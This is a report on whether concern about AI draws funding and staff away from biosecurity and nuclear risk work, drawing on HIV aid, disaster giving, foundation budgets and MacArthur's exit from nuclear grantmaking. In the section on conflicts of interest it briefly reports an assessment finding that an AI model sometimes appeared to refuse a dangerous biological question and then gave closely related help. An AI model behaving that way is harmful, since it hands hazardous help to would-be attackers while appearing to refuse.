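HIV brought far more money into its field than bioterrorism did, and over a longer period. Adjusted for inflation, aid for HIV rose from $1.4 billion in 2000 to $11 billion in 2015, according to *The effect of facility-based antiretroviral therapy programs on outpatient services*. *How HIV/AIDS scale-up has impacted on non-HIV priority services in Zambia* reports that HIV's share of all health aid grew from just over 3 percent in 1990 to either 23 or 47 percent in 2007, depending on the data source. Because the two estimates differ so widely, claims based on a field's share of aid may be unreliable.

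*‘Show me the money’*, a history of American health aid, reports that HIV funding in 2003 and 2004 exceeded the government's entire annual health budget in Uganda and Ethiopia. It also reports that donors gave Rwanda $47 million for HIV and $18 million for malaria, the country's leading cause of illness and death. *How countries cope with competing demands and expectations* quotes a donor official in Ghana who said HIV money was "dwarfing all kinds of other things". From 2007, critics such as Roger England argued in the *British Medical Journal* that HIV received more money than its share of the global disease burden justified. *The history of AIDS exceptionalism* identifies damage to poor countries' health systems as the critics' strongest argument.

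In 2008, the political scientist Jeremy Shiffman published the first systematic attempt to find out whether HIV funding had reduced other health aid. He compared donors' spending on HIV, population programmes, health systems and other infectious diseases from 1992 to 2005. Aid for population programmes, which include family planning, stagnated as HIV aid rose sharply. But total aid for health and population quadrupled, so some other programmes grew too. Shiffman concluded that HIV was probably displacing other aid and that the growing total had lessened the effect.

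*'Show me the money'* follows American aid up to 2019 and finds much the same pattern. HIV funding rose with the total, which suggests it was largely additional, while the shares going to health systems and reproductive health fell. Neither study could determine what donors would have given without HIV. Family planning, for example, had opponents in Washington who could have held down its budget even if there had been no HIV funding.

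In 2011, Grace Lordan, Kam Ki Tang and Fabrizio Carmignani tried to get a better estimate of what would have happened to other health aid without the rise in HIV aid. Their regression followed aid to individual countries, allowing for lasting differences between countries and for changes that affected all of them in a given year. It tested whether a country whose HIV aid rose unusually fast then received less for other diseases than its own history and the worldwide trend would predict. Such countries did receive less for malaria and general health, and the effect on malaria was large. The regression showed no such effect for tuberculosis.

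Malaria aid was growing strongly worldwide at the time, so the result mostly means that in countries where HIV aid surged, malaria aid grew less than it otherwise would have. That is still crowding out, though it would not have been visible in a simple chart of malaria spending. The estimate could mislead if donors sent HIV money to places where malaria was already becoming less urgent for some other reason. The tuberculosis result makes medical sense because tuberculosis is a leading cause of death among people with HIV, so HIV programmes have good reason to treat it.

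Karen Grépin looked at health services instead of funding. Her 2012 study of sub-Saharan Africa between 2003 and 2010 found that HIV aid reduced childhood immunisation in some countries, most clearly in those with the fewest health workers per person. The aid also seemed to increase some maternal health services, such as blood tests during pregnancy.

These results fit what the aid paid for. A clinic that tests pregnant women for HIV already has the needle, the technician and the laboratory, so it can test for syphilis or anaemia at little extra cost. *Impact of global health governance on country health systems* reports that HIV donors in Nigeria repaired clinics and improved laboratories in particular. Vaccinating children, however, takes nurses' time. *Exploring perceived effects from loss of PEPFAR support for outreach*, a study of American-funded HIV work in Kenya and Uganda, notes that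 outreach programmes across the region have taken health workers away from their regular duties. Grépin's finding on immunisation is what one would expect where nurses were already scarce.

AI doesn't compete for nurses, and no country receives AI safety aid larger than its health budget. The comparison fits small governments better. If a foreign ministry has two officials who cover every kind of weapon and emerging technology, a year of AI summits could take up much of the time they would otherwise spend on biological weapons, even if the ministry's budget didn't change.

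### Rival disease campaigns

American medical research has had a longer series of rival causes. Campaigners against AIDS and breast cancer won large increases in federal research money in the 1980s and 1990s, and groups for many other diseases copied them. If each campaign took its gains from the others, the lobbying would have moved money between diseases without curing more people.

In a 2012 article, the sociologist Rachel Kahn Best examined 19 years of data on 53 diseases. Diseases with more advocacy gained more federal research funding. The campaigns also changed how officials thought about the whole budget. Patients came to be seen as its main beneficiaries, whereas earlier debates had paid more attention to scientists, and people began comparing diseases by dollars spent per death. These comparisons help neglected diseases that kill many people. But judgements about which patients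 deserved help also began to matter more, which hurts diseases that the public blames on patients, such as lung cancer.

Comparing diseases can show which ones gained funding relative to others, but it is a poor way to detect whether total funding grew. Suppose breast cancer campaigners persuade Congress to raise the entire NIH budget by 5 percent, and breast cancer funding rises by 10 percent. The comparison would detect breast cancer's extra 5 percentage points but not the increase the campaigners won for other diseases. Something like this may have happened when Congress doubled the NIH budget between 1998 and 2003, since disease groups lobbied together for the increase. But universities and drug companies also lobbied for it, and the government was running a surplus when the doubling began.

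Deepak Hegde and Bhaven Sampat found a clearer case of redirection in 2015, when they studied lobbying for rare diseases. They looked at its effect on "soft earmarks", passages in congressional committee reports that urge the NIH to do more about a particular disease. More lobbying was associated with more soft earmarks, and soft earmarks were associated with more NIH funding for the disease. Soft earmarks come with no extra money, so if the NIH acts on one, it must pay from a budget that Congress has already fixed, leaving less for other research.

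If the NIH moves $10 million from a $30 billion budget to a rare disease and spreads the loss evenly, every other programme loses about 0.03 percent, a hardly noticeable cut. Crowding out by a small field is therefore nearly impossible to detect in budget data, even when simple arithmetic shows that it must have occurred.

Like these campaigns, AI safety, biosecurity and arms control groups approach many of the same legislators and donors, but they have no common budget like that of the NIH. Diplomats, health agencies and technical standards bodies get their money through separate decisions, so praise for AI safety in one committee's report would rarely reduce funding for nuclear inspectors.

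### Money, staff and spare uses

The same few conditions account for most of the differences between these cases.

| Case | Was the new money additional? | Did the same people have to do both jobs? | Could the new capability serve older work? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biodefence research | Yes, for NIAID | Some scientists switched | Often |
| Smallpox campaign | Partly, but it came late | Yes | Somewhat |
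| FEMA | Yes, but mostly for terrorism | Often | Yes, where grant rules allowed |
| HIV aid | Largely | Yes, where health workers were few | Laboratories more than outreach |
| Soft earmarks | No | Unclear | Rarely |

Additional money protects older work only if it can buy more of the staff and other resources that the new work uses up. NIAID could pay for more grants because many scientists at American universities were competing for them. In 2004 it was funding only about a quarter of applications. But a county health department couldn't hire an experienced nurse at short notice at any salary it could afford. Shortages like that ease with time. State health departments more than doubled their epidemiology staff in about two years, which suggests that studies will find more harm in the first year of a funding boom than in the fifth.

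Whether a capability built for one threat helps with others depends on how people manage it as well as on its design. Radios bought for responding to terrorist attacks also work in a flood, but a fire chief whose grant pays only for terrorism exercises will practise responding to attacks.

AI seems fairly unlikely to draw money away from the older fields, since much of the spending on AI safety comes from AI companies and from people who became rich through them. Competition for staff is a greater concern. Few arms inspectors can retrain as machine learning engineers, but generalists such as policy analysts, civil servants and foundation officers can move to AI easily, and so can biosecurity specialists who understand it. AI safety work also probably has fewer other uses than biodefence work did, since a laboratory built to study anthrax can readily switch to influenza, while a method for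 detecting deception in a language model doesn't help a hospital.

These precedents also involved much more public alarm than AI has caused so far. Anthrax had killed people and September 11 had killed thousands before Congress sharply increased biodefence funding, and HIV was killing more than a million people a year when aid began to grow rapidly. Without a comparable disaster, governments are unlikely to spend on AI safety at that rate, so both the gains and the losses for older fields should be smaller.

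The cases are also not a random sample, because complaints from microbiologists, county health officials and family planning groups prompted much of the research. People whose field benefits from a new danger have less reason to ask for a study, so the published record probably makes competition look more common than it is.

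## How large donors divide money between AI and biosecurity

Private donors can meet a new need by giving more in total, but a government agency can't spend more once the legislature has set its budget. If donors usually respond this way, AI safety could attract large gifts without reducing donations to biosecurity. Economists have looked for this response mainly after disasters, which create sudden needs unrelated to how generous people already felt.

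### Giving after disasters

Britain's Disasters Emergency Committee launches a national appeal on behalf of thirteen large aid charities when a humanitarian crisis is severe enough. *Lift and Shift* (Scharf, Smith and Ottoni-Wilhelm, 2022) examines whether these appeals increase total giving or only shift it from other charities or later months. A 2017 version of the paper describes data on 4.5 million donations by 107,559 people to more than 80,000 charities between June 2009 and July 2014. The donors all used bank accounts that exist only for charitable giving. Scharf and colleagues compared giving in the twenty weeks after each of six appeals with giving in other periods, allowing for seasonal patterns and the long-term trend.

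In the first five weeks, donations to the thirteen aid charities were nearly five times their usual level, and donations to all other charities rose by 10 percent. Over the next five weeks, donations to the other charities fell below their usual level, and over the full twenty weeks those charities neither gained nor lost. If the appeals had taken all their money from other charities, those charities would have lost 4.5 percent, which the data rule out. Total donations rose by almost 7 percent.

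Disaster appeals appeared to help other charities in the first five weeks but harm them in the next five, so a researcher's conclusion would have depended on which weeks were counted.

The average may also hide a loss for health charities, which received about 5 percent less over the twenty weeks. This may be due to chance, because Scharf and colleagues tested six categories of charity, and six independent tests at the usual 5 percent threshold produce at least one false positive about a quarter of the time. But if the loss is real, one cause can lose money even when all other charities as a group do not.

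It is unclear why other charities gained at first. The 2017 version reports that only people who gave to disaster appeals also gave more elsewhere, and cites this as evidence that the appeals don't simply remind everybody of charity. In the American Economic Association's interview *Fundraising Appeals and the Lift/Shift Question* (2022), Sarah Smith nevertheless favours a version of the reminder explanation. The two views are compatible if an appeal reminds only the people it moves to give. Concern about AI might similarly lead new AI safety donors to give to pandemic prevention, without changing anyone else's giving.

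Deryugina and Marx (2021), in *Is the Supply of Charitable Donations Fixed?*, studied American tornadoes, which strike unpredictably and damage only a small area. They combined tax records from about 27,000 postal areas with the paths of 327 fatal tornadoes between 2002 and 2017. Their main analysis covered people who lived in the same state as a tornado but more than 20 miles away from it. These people's donations rose by about $2.2 million for each death. The standard error is $1.1 million, so giving probably rose, but the true increase could plausibly be anywhere from $0.1 million to $4.3 million.

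Deryugina and Marx also checked whether charities based in the donors' own areas lost money, and found no sign of it. They couldn't check charities in other states, so they could have missed losses at a national medical charity. Their records cover only the roughly 30 percent of households that itemise their tax deductions, but those households make about 84 percent of individual donations.

Laboratory experiments tend to give the opposite result. In many, a chance to give to one charity reduces gifts to others. Laura Gee and Jonathan Meer, in a 2019 review quoted by Deryugina and Marx, called the evidence "decidedly mixed" on whether people have a fixed budget for altruism.

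### From households to foundations

A foundation setting its annual budget is probably more like a participant in a laboratory donation experiment than a household responding to news of a tornado. In a typical experiment, participants divide a sum of money they are given, so a dollar for one charity can't go to another. A household that hears about a tornado can give more by putting off a purchase, such as a sofa. A foundation's money is already meant for charity, so it can give more this year only if its donors add to the fund or if it spends money that it would otherwise have given away later.

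This matters for Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, who fund most of Coefficient Giving's work through their foundation, Good Ventures, and who promised in 2010 to give away most of their wealth. If they keep that promise, the size of their fortune largely determines how much they will give over their lifetimes. An extra $100 million for AI safety in 2026 then reduces later giving by $100 million plus whatever that money would have earned. Biosecurity could lose some of that later money even if its grants rise in 2026, much as the other British charities gained first and lost afterwards. It would not lose money if the fortune grew enough to cover the difference.

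The disaster studies also follow donors for only twenty weeks or a year, whereas foundations run programmes for decades. AI safety groups will go on asking for money after a disaster appeal would have ended. The studies are good evidence that giving to one cause doesn't have to reduce giving to others, but weak evidence about what any particular foundation will do. AI safety and biosecurity have too few large donors for a similar statistical test, so it makes more sense to examine the donors individually.

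### Coefficient Giving's two programmes

Coefficient Giving funds both fields on a large scale. It published its figures in *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* in early September 2026.

| Commitments, in millions of dollars | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding | 168 | 351 | over 1,000 (expected for the full year) |
| Biosecurity | 30 | 65 | over 150 (so far) |
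| Biosecurity's share of the two | 15% | 16% | not comparable |

Funding for the AI and biosecurity programmes roughly doubled in 2025. Biosecurity grew slightly faster, so AI didn't take any of its share of funding that year. In dollars, however, AI gained more, with an increase of $183 million compared with $35 million for biosecurity.

The 2026 figures cover twelve months for AI but only about eight for biosecurity, so biosecurity's share of about 13 percent of the combined total doesn't establish a fall from 2025. If biosecurity grants continued at the same pace to December, they would reach $225 million, or 18 percent of the combined total. With AI at $1 billion, biosecurity would need $185 million by the end of the year to keep its 2025 share.

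A few large grants could easily change the result. Coefficient Giving committed $352 million to its AI portfolio in August, slightly more than in all of 2025. One AI grant, $160 million for a new alignment research organisation called Resolution, was about as large as all the year's biosecurity grants up to September combined. Some of these commitments also cover several years, such as a three-year, $68 million renewal for the research group Epoch AI, so a jump in commitments overstates the jump in what grantees spend that year.

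Biosecurity's share depends even more on which grants count as AI. The AI row may leave out grants for AI policy, which would make biosecurity's true share lower. Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) gives a narrower series that counts only technical AI safety research, which grew from $46 million in 2024 to $157 million in 2025. Measured against that series, biosecurity's share falls from 39 percent to 29 percent, whereas it stays stable over the same two years when measured against the broader AI row.

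Most of the growth in Coefficient Giving's AI programme can't have come from biosecurity, however biosecurity is defined. The increase from $351 million to $1 billion is about $650 million, ten times what biosecurity received in 2025.

Other causes don't seem to have lost funding to the growth either, at least in 2025. Total giving rose by more than 50 percent that year, to over $1 billion. After subtracting the AI and biosecurity figures, giving to everything else, including global health and farm animal welfare, rose by more than $100 million. Coefficient Giving says it is also significantly expanding its work on global health and farm animals in 2026.

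Foundations probably spend about $1 billion a year on biosecurity, broadly defined, although estimates depend heavily on what counts. Most of the money comes from a few very large health funders, such as the Wellcome Trust and the Gates Foundation, and goes to vaccines, disease surveillance and research on how microbes cause illness. Few of those funders concentrate on engineered pandemics that could kill a large part of humanity. Coefficient Giving does, so cutting its programme would hardly affect vaccine research as a whole but could badly damage work on such pandemics.

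### How Coefficient Giving sets budgets

Coefficient Giving's CEO explained the principle behind these totals in a letter dated March 12, 2026. Like the imaginary planner with $100 million, the organisation tries to equalise marginal returns within its causes and sometimes across them. But it has to guess how much a grant reduces the chance of an event that has never happened, whereas the planner knew what each dollar would achieve.

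A funder following this rule sets a minimum cost-effectiveness, or "bar", and funds the grants that meet it. Suppose the biosecurity team has four possible grants of $20 million each, and expects them to do 14, 12, 11 and 9 units of good per dollar. With a bar of 10, the team makes the first three. Excellent new AI projects might compete for the same money and raise the bar to 11.5, leaving biosecurity with two grants. Alternatively, the AI boom might bring in so much new money that the bar falls to 8 and biosecurity gets all four. AI's effect on biosecurity funding therefore depends on whether it adds more to the demand for Coefficient Giving's money or to the supply.

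The letter describes both effects. Good Ventures is "eager to accelerate their giving", and the AI boom may produce many new philanthropists. Nearly every fund had a higher budget for 2026, so the CEO wanted staff to spend less time on marginal trade-offs and more on ambitious projects. But the letter says good opportunities still far exceed the available money, and the organisation faces "some zero-sum budget decisions across worldviews and funds". A *worldview* here is a set of assumptions about what matters most, such as how much weight to give future generations or animals.

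These decisions may affect biosecurity more than global health. AI safety and biosecurity are both part of Coefficient Giving's work on global catastrophic risks, share a senior manager, and appeal to people who care about the long-term future. If Coefficient Giving divides its money first between worldviews and then among causes within each, AI will compete more directly with biosecurity than with malaria nets. This is a guess, because the letter doesn't specify which funds have faced zero-sum decisions.

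Events since March suggest that supply has grown faster so far. The CEO warned in the letter that AI giving might not increase dramatically in 2026, because some teams would focus on building new organisations that could absorb more money later. Six months later, AI giving was on course to almost triple. The biosecurity budget had already more than doubled by then, whereas it should have stalled if it had been paying for the unexpected increase in AI giving.

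That doesn't show that AI caused biosecurity to grow, since there are at least three plausible explanations:

- People who expect powerful AI within a few years have a reason to spend their fortunes sooner, including on pandemics. Coefficient Giving says that money given now is worth more than money given in two years, because organisations need time to hire and plan.
- The fortune behind Good Ventures may have grown. This would be a common cause of growth in both programmes.
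- The biosecurity team may simply have found better projects. It has worked on *mirror bacteria*, hypothetical organisms built from mirror-image versions of life's usual molecules, which immune systems might not recognise. It also has a plan for defending against engineered pandemics, which includes better respirators and cleaner air in buildings. Neither depends on AI.

The first explanation would make AI a complement to biosecurity, while the third would mean that biosecurity might have grown just as much without AI. Internal budget documents could help distinguish the two. The first would look weaker if biosecurity's 2026 budget was already rising before the organisation became more worried about AI. Money may also not be the main limit, since Coefficient Giving says a shortage of staff holds it back most.

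### The OpenAI Foundation

The OpenAI Foundation is a new donor whose money comes from its stake in OpenAI. It owns about a quarter of the company, worth some $220 billion at the company's spring 2026 valuation. In March 2026 its board chair, Bret Taylor, announced in *Update on the OpenAI Foundation* that it expected to invest at least $1 billion over the next year in life sciences, jobs and the economy, community programmes and "AI resilience", which includes biosecurity. The foundation had previously promised $25 billion, with no deadline, for AI resilience and curing diseases.

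News reports that link the $1 billion to biological threats can make the biosecurity programme sound much larger than it is. In June, the head of the resilience programme, Wojciech Zaremba, wrote in *Resilience in the age of AI* that the foundation was finalising more than $130 million in resilience grants for biosecurity, cybersecurity, the safety of AI models and AI's effects on young people. He didn't say how much each area would receive.

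The clearest example of a biosecurity grant is the $17.2 million announced in August 2026 for the detection team at SecureBio, an American nonprofit. The team looks for new outbreaks by sequencing the genetic material in wastewater and nasal swabs. Unlike ordinary tests for a list of known germs, this method could also detect an unknown virus. SecureBio plans to use the grant to cut the time between collecting a sample and getting a usable result from fourteen days to three, and to start collecting swabs in three more cities.

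This grant very probably increased what biosecurity researchers could do. SecureBio's laboratory could process more than 80 samples a week, but it ran well below capacity because sequencing supplies cost so much. Concern about AI also seems to have led to the grant, which began with a conversation in May 2025 between SecureBio and Yo Shavit, who worked on national security policy at OpenAI and wanted to prepare for models that could help attackers start pandemics. Shavit later moved to the foundation. SecureBio had already received money from Coefficient Giving and others, so it might eventually have found another donor, but probably not as quickly.

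The foundation's other grants put the size of this one in perspective.

| Purpose | Amount | Announced in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Life sciences and curing diseases, first grants | $100 million | April |
| SecureBio's outbreak detection | $17.2 million | August |
| Public datasets for health research | over $125 million | September |
| Community nonprofits | $50 million | October |

The dataset figure comes from *Public Data for Health* (Mahajan and Trefethen, 2026), and the community figure comes from the OpenAI Foundation's *Supporting Communities* (2026), which lists 163 recipients. The SecureBio grant is less than 2 percent of the promised $1 billion. The true total for biosecurity may be considerably higher, because the foundation was preparing other resilience grants and some of the health data concern epidemiology. On October 1, the June article was still the latest resilience news on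 the foundation's homepage.

OpenAI the company makes separate and much smaller grants, including those in its *New policy ideas for the Intelligence Age* (2026). One went to the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a nonprofit that works on both nuclear and biological dangers, for a project on sharing information about biological threats from AI. The 14 recipients shared $1 million, an average of about $71,000 each, according to Scientific American's *OpenAI funds research to try to stop AI from being used to make bioweapons*. Each could also receive up to $1 million in credits for using OpenAI's models. The credits could be worth fourteen times as much as the cash, so adding the two together would greatly overstate how many people the grants could employ. Counting the credits that the two companies promised to the British biosecurity laboratory as cash would be misleading in the same way.

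### Anthropic's founders and staff

Anthropic's founders could eventually make even larger gifts. The company went public on November 19, 2026, and the first day's trading valued it at roughly $1.75 trillion, according to the Associated Press in *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026). Forbes estimated earlier in the year that each of the seven founders owned just over 1.8 percent of the company. They have promised to give away 80 percent of their equity, which would be about a tenth of the company, or $175 billion at that price. The true figure is probably somewhat lower, because the company has issued new shares since that estimate.

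Even a small share of the money the founders have promised would greatly increase biosecurity funding. If they gave the field 1 percent of $175 billion over ten years, it would receive $175 million a year, more than Coefficient Giving had committed to it in 2026 by early September. But the founders have promised only a total, with none of it reserved for biosecurity, and the promise is apparently not legally binding.

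Many employees have also pledged shares, and Anthropic has promised to match some of those donations. Most observers expect AI safety to benefit most. Some staff already support biosecurity, and Anthropic employees had given money to SecureBio before the flotation. Those gifts are a reason for modest optimism about biosecurity funding, but they are weak evidence of how donors would divide a sum thousands of times larger.

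The flotation is also too recent to have changed giving much. Founders and employees of a newly listed company usually have to wait several months to sell their shares. Donors can also put shares into a *donor-advised fund*, an account that gives them an immediate tax deduction and lets them choose charities later. Early reports of huge donations could therefore describe money that no biosecurity or AI safety group has yet received.

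### Relying on one industry

AI wealth seems to be helping biosecurity so far, but it also makes the field's funding depend on AI companies' share prices. The OpenAI Foundation's endowment is mostly OpenAI stock, and the Anthropic donors hold Anthropic stock. Coefficient Giving has been reducing its reliance on Good Ventures, and in 2025 it raised more than $200 million from other donors, over twice as much as the year before. But if many of those donors also made their money in AI, its funding will be almost as exposed to a fall in AI share prices as before.

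Share prices can change these plans quickly. By December 4, Anthropic's shares were about 45 percent above their offer price (Fortune, *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating*, 2026), up from 17 percent at the end of the first day of trading two weeks earlier. That gain, which could reverse just as quickly, added roughly $40 billion to the value of the founders' pledges, more than 200 times what Coefficient Giving had committed to biosecurity in 2026 by September.

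AI safety and pandemic prevention both lost funding when the FTX Future Fund collapsed in 2022. The fund had opened that February with money from the owners of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. The exchange went bankrupt in November, the fund's staff resigned, and some grantees never received money they had been promised. People who had left other jobs to start new projects then had to compete for much less funding.

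A funding boom followed by a crash can still leave a field better off than no boom. For example, a biosecurity group might receive $10 million a year from older donors and another $15 million from AI money. If the AI money then fell by 80 percent, to $3 million, the group would have to make painful cuts, but its budget of $13 million would still be larger than before the boom. If the older donors had withdrawn $5 million when the new money arrived, the group would have only $8 million after the crash, which is less than it had before the boom.

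Much therefore depends on whether older donors stay, which grantees can partly influence. In 2011, the economists James Andreoni and Abigail Payne found that for each dollar of government grants, American charities lost about 75 cents in private donations, mainly because they put less effort into fundraising. A biosecurity group with a large new grant from an AI donor might also do less fundraising. At least one older foundation still funds work on AI and biology. The Hewlett Foundation, whose wealth comes from an earlier generation of computing, gave $3.4 million for research on how well AI models' test scores predict what people can do in a real laboratory, according to UVA School of Data Science's *Hewlett Foundation Awards $3.4M to Study AI and Biosecurity Risks*.

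Donors from the AI industry may also have different priorities from older biosecurity funders. Zaremba says the OpenAI Foundation will favour defences that work against any pathogen, such as early detection, protective equipment and indoor air cleaning. These would also help against a natural influenza pandemic, so the donors' interest in AI does little harm to preparation for one. Diplomacy over governments' own biological weapons programmes has less to do with AI, and could be neglected if AI donors came to dominate the field.

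A conflict of interest is harder to rule out. SecureBio tests AI models, including OpenAI's, for dangerous biological knowledge, and the OpenAI Foundation's board is almost the same as the company's. SecureBio says that the grant can pay only for detection, that a separate team with its own budget does the testing, and that nothing in the agreement limits what its staff can publish. There is some evidence that these protections work. In April 2026, while the foundation was still considering the grant, SecureBio published an assessment reporting that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 sometimes appeared to refuse a dangerous question and then gave closely related help.

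One critical report can't show how SecureBio would behave after years of support. The more likely problem is that its criticism would soften gradually, without anyone asking for it and with few people noticing. Pressure also comes from AI companies, which often pay for tests of their own models. OpenAI paid for the GPT-5.5 assessment, and that payment ties SecureBio's testing team to the company more directly than the detection grant does.

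AI companies might also use donations like this one as an excuse to relax their own safeguards, which would offset some of the benefit of the extra biosecurity funding. This effect is probably small for outbreak detection, which helps only after a pathogen has begun to spread and so can't replace safeguards that keep a model from helping an attacker. It could become more serious if companies cited their donations when arguing against regulation.

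On balance, biosecurity groups have good reason to accept AI money but should be careful about using it for recurring costs. SecureBio's grant pays for about a year of faster and wider sequencing, and protecting a whole country would cost far more. SecureBio hopes the results will show philanthropists and governments what a larger system would cost and achieve. If a government then took over the running costs, the system would no longer depend directly on the price of AI shares.

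## Why nuclear risk philanthropy shrank

AI wealth has helped biosecurity so far, but nuclear risk reduction has fared much worse in recent years. The MacArthur Foundation, the field's largest foundation funder, announced in 2021 that it was leaving. A new donor planned to replace much of that money but went bankrupt, and the largest foundation funder of AI safety decided to concentrate on AI and biosecurity. At first sight, this is the strongest case of AI crowding out work on an older danger. Governments spend far more on nonproliferation than foundations do, but foundations pay for research, advocacy and unofficial diplomacy that governments don't control.

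### How much funding fell

By the steepest estimate, philanthropic funding for nuclear issues fell by two-thirds, from $83.7 million in 2018 to $27.2 million in 2021. The estimate appears in *What will be the level of philanthropic funding for nuclear issues*, a question that opened for betting on the forecasting website Manifold in about 2022. The question cites the Peace and Security Funding Map, an online database run by Candid, a nonprofit that collects grant records, and the Peace and Security Funders Group, an association of foundations. The two organisations also publish an index with much lower totals.

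| Grants for nuclear issues, in millions of dollars | Published index | Figures on Manifold |
|---|---|---|
| 2013 | 29.8 | – |
| 2016 | – | 45.9 |
| 2017 | 48.1 | 72.9 |
| 2018 | 37 | 83.7 |
| 2019 | – | 49.8 |
| 2020 | – | 33.5 |
| 2021 | – | 27.2 |

The index figures for 2013 and 2017 come from the *Peace and Security Funding Index* (Foundation Center and Peace and Security Funders Group, 2016; Candid and Peace and Security Funders Group, 2019). The 2018 index figure comes from *Carnegie Corporation of New York Among Nuclear Security Funders* (Longley, 2020). The Manifold figure for 2018 is more than twice as high, and one series shows a rise in funding from 2017 to 2018 while the other shows a fall.

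Part of the gap may come from what each series counts. The index leaves out grants from one foundation to another to avoid counting the same money twice. The map adds new records continuously. It also covers US government grants, according to a summary of Candid and the Peace and Security Funders Group's *Peace and Security Funding Index*. Either difference could raise the map's total, so $83.7 million is an unreliable baseline for measuring a decline in foundation money.

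The figure for 2021 is probably too low because foundations report their grants late. The 2017 totals came out in 2019, and Candid gave foundations until the end of June 2020 to submit their 2019 grants. Anyone who counted the 2021 grants in 2022 would have missed many of them.

MacArthur's giving provides a rough check on the $27.2 million total for 2021. *Nuclear Weapons Are an Ever-Present Danger*, a 2022 opinion article in the Chronicle of Philanthropy by two Funders Group staff members, reports that nearly 60 percent of philanthropic money for nuclear issues in 2021 came from MacArthur. If the total is right, MacArthur gave about $16 million and all other foundations together gave about $11 million. Carnegie Corporation of New York, the field's other large funder, expected to give around $8 million in 2020, and a similar amount in 2021 would have left very little from the remaining foundations.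 MacArthur's estimated $16 million was roughly its usual amount, so its exit can't explain the fall in funding between 2018 and 2021.

The same article puts nuclear issues at less than 1 percent of all peace and security funding in 2021, whereas the index put them at 11 percent in 2017. The 2021 total is so large that it almost certainly includes US government money, so the apparent collapse in share may be misleading.

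Multi-year grants also make annual totals fluctuate. Peace and Security Funders Group's *Peace and Security Grantmaking by U.S. Foundations, 2008–2009* (2010) shows MacArthur's peace and security grants falling from $34 million in 2008 to $15 million in 2009, largely because MacArthur made big multi-year commitments in 2008 and the report counted them in full that year. Some of the 2018 peak may likewise be money that grantees spent in 2019 and 2020.

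Toma (2022), in *The Changing Landscape of Nuclear Security Philanthropy*, gives a more trustworthy figure, averaged over several years. It puts private funding at about $47 million a year, of which about $15 million came from MacArthur. Toma was the Funders Group's executive director and used its data. On these figures, the field would lose just under a third of its philanthropic money with MacArthur's departure, a serious loss but much less than two-thirds.

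### Earlier departures

Foundations had been leaving the field since the 1980s. According to a count by Mitchel Wallerstein, then a vice president at the MacArthur Foundation, 75 foundations made grants in international security in 1984, 55 in 1988 and 25 in 1994 (cited in Persbo and Seyle, *Reclaiming Relevance*, 2025). The W. Alton Jones Foundation stopped making such grants in the following decade, and the Ford Foundation announced in 2009 that it was ending its international security programme.

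The Cold War's end made nuclear war seem less likely, and some funders thought that arms control had stalled. Others doubted that private money had contributed much to arms control's successes. Foundations that stayed in international security also turned towards terrorism and civil wars. Nuclear work therefore competed with newer concerns, but AI wasn't one of them.

Funding didn't decline steadily as the number of funders fell. In 2008 and 2009, foundations gave an average of $38 million a year to control and eliminate weapons, mostly nuclear ones. The index puts funding for nuclear issues at $29.8 million in 2013, and GiveWell's *Nuclear security* similarly estimates that major American foundations gave about $30 million a year. Funding rose after 2013, partly because MacArthur began a large new programme in 2015. Without MacArthur's $15 million, Toma's figure of $47 million falls to $32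 million, so MacArthur's departure returned funding roughly to its 2013 level. Because of inflation, the same sum now pays for fewer people.

### MacArthur's exit

MacArthur had funded work on international security since 1984. In 2015 it made nuclear weapons one of its "big bets", time-limited programmes with very ambitious aims, and it gave about $100 million over the next six years. According to the Arms Control Association's *'A Blow' to Efforts to Reduce Nuclear Risks*, the foundation had hoped to end production of the material that fuels nuclear weapons and eliminate stockpiles of it by 2025. The stockpiles could have fuelled tens of thousands of additional weapons, and the governments that held them showed little interest in giving them up.

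| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| Late 2020 | MacArthur reviews its nuclear strategy |
| February 2021 | MacArthur tells grantees that it will leave the field |
| Mid-2022 | MacArthur's target date for committing the last of its nuclear money |
| November 11, 2022 | The cryptocurrency exchange FTX files for bankruptcy |
| November 30, 2022 | OpenAI releases ChatGPT |
| 2024 | MacArthur's nuclear programme formally ends |

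The MacArthur Foundation said it was winding down its nuclear security funding because it saw no "line of sight" to its goal. Its *Nuclear Challenges* attributes this conclusion to a 2020 evaluation, which found that grantees had done useful work but that neither the foundation's spending nor the political situation offered a path to the goal. The programme's managing director gave the same reason in Inside Philanthropy's *How MacArthur Is Winding Down 40 Years of Nuclear Security Funding*.

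MacArthur's explanation that its strategy wouldn't work is fairly credible, since a foundation gains little by admitting this. But it explains why MacArthur dropped a particular goal better than why it left the whole field. The Arms Control Association, which received $400,000 a year from the foundation out of a budget of $1.6 million, asked why the board hadn't chosen more achievable nuclear goals. Some observers suspect that internal politics and changing priorities mattered more than the evaluation.

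MacArthur's last nuclear grants show no sign that AI was among its changing priorities, although it could have been. Its final nuclear programme distributed about $30 million in 52 grants and had four themes: bringing new people into the field, questioning the theory of nuclear deterrence, managing the security risks of using nuclear power to address climate change, and supporting a few core organisations. If MacArthur left for another cause, climate change or racial justice seems more likely than AI.

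MacArthur did fund AI work afterwards. In November 2023 it was one of ten foundations that pledged money for work on AI's present harms. In October 2025 it helped launch Humanity AI, a group of ten foundations that promised $500 million over five years for work on how AI affects jobs, education, democracy and other parts of life.

A foundation can move money between causes, so some of what MacArthur would once have spent on arms control may now pay for work on AI. But that doesn't mean AI caused the exit, because by 2023 the foundation had already decided to spend nothing more on nuclear weapons, and without AI it would probably have spent the money on another programme. The timing isn't fully conclusive, since MacArthur already had a programme on technology in the public interest when it made the decision. That programme was never mainly about catastrophes, though, so it is a poor example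 of one catastrophic risk displacing another.

### Why nobody replaced the money

In June 2022, Toma estimated that total funding would fall by only $5 million, to $42 million, once MacArthur's final grants ran out. Her estimate included the roughly $10 million a year that Longview Philanthropy planned to give to nuclear work. Longview had already hired Carl Robichaud, who had run nuclear grantmaking at Carnegie.

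Most of Longview's money was supposed to come from the FTX Future Fund, which collapsed that November. Longview was left with around $500,000 for nuclear grants in 2023, a twentieth of what it had planned. The gap that Toma had put at $5 million a year was now closer to $14.5 million. The same collapse also took money from AI safety and pandemic prevention.

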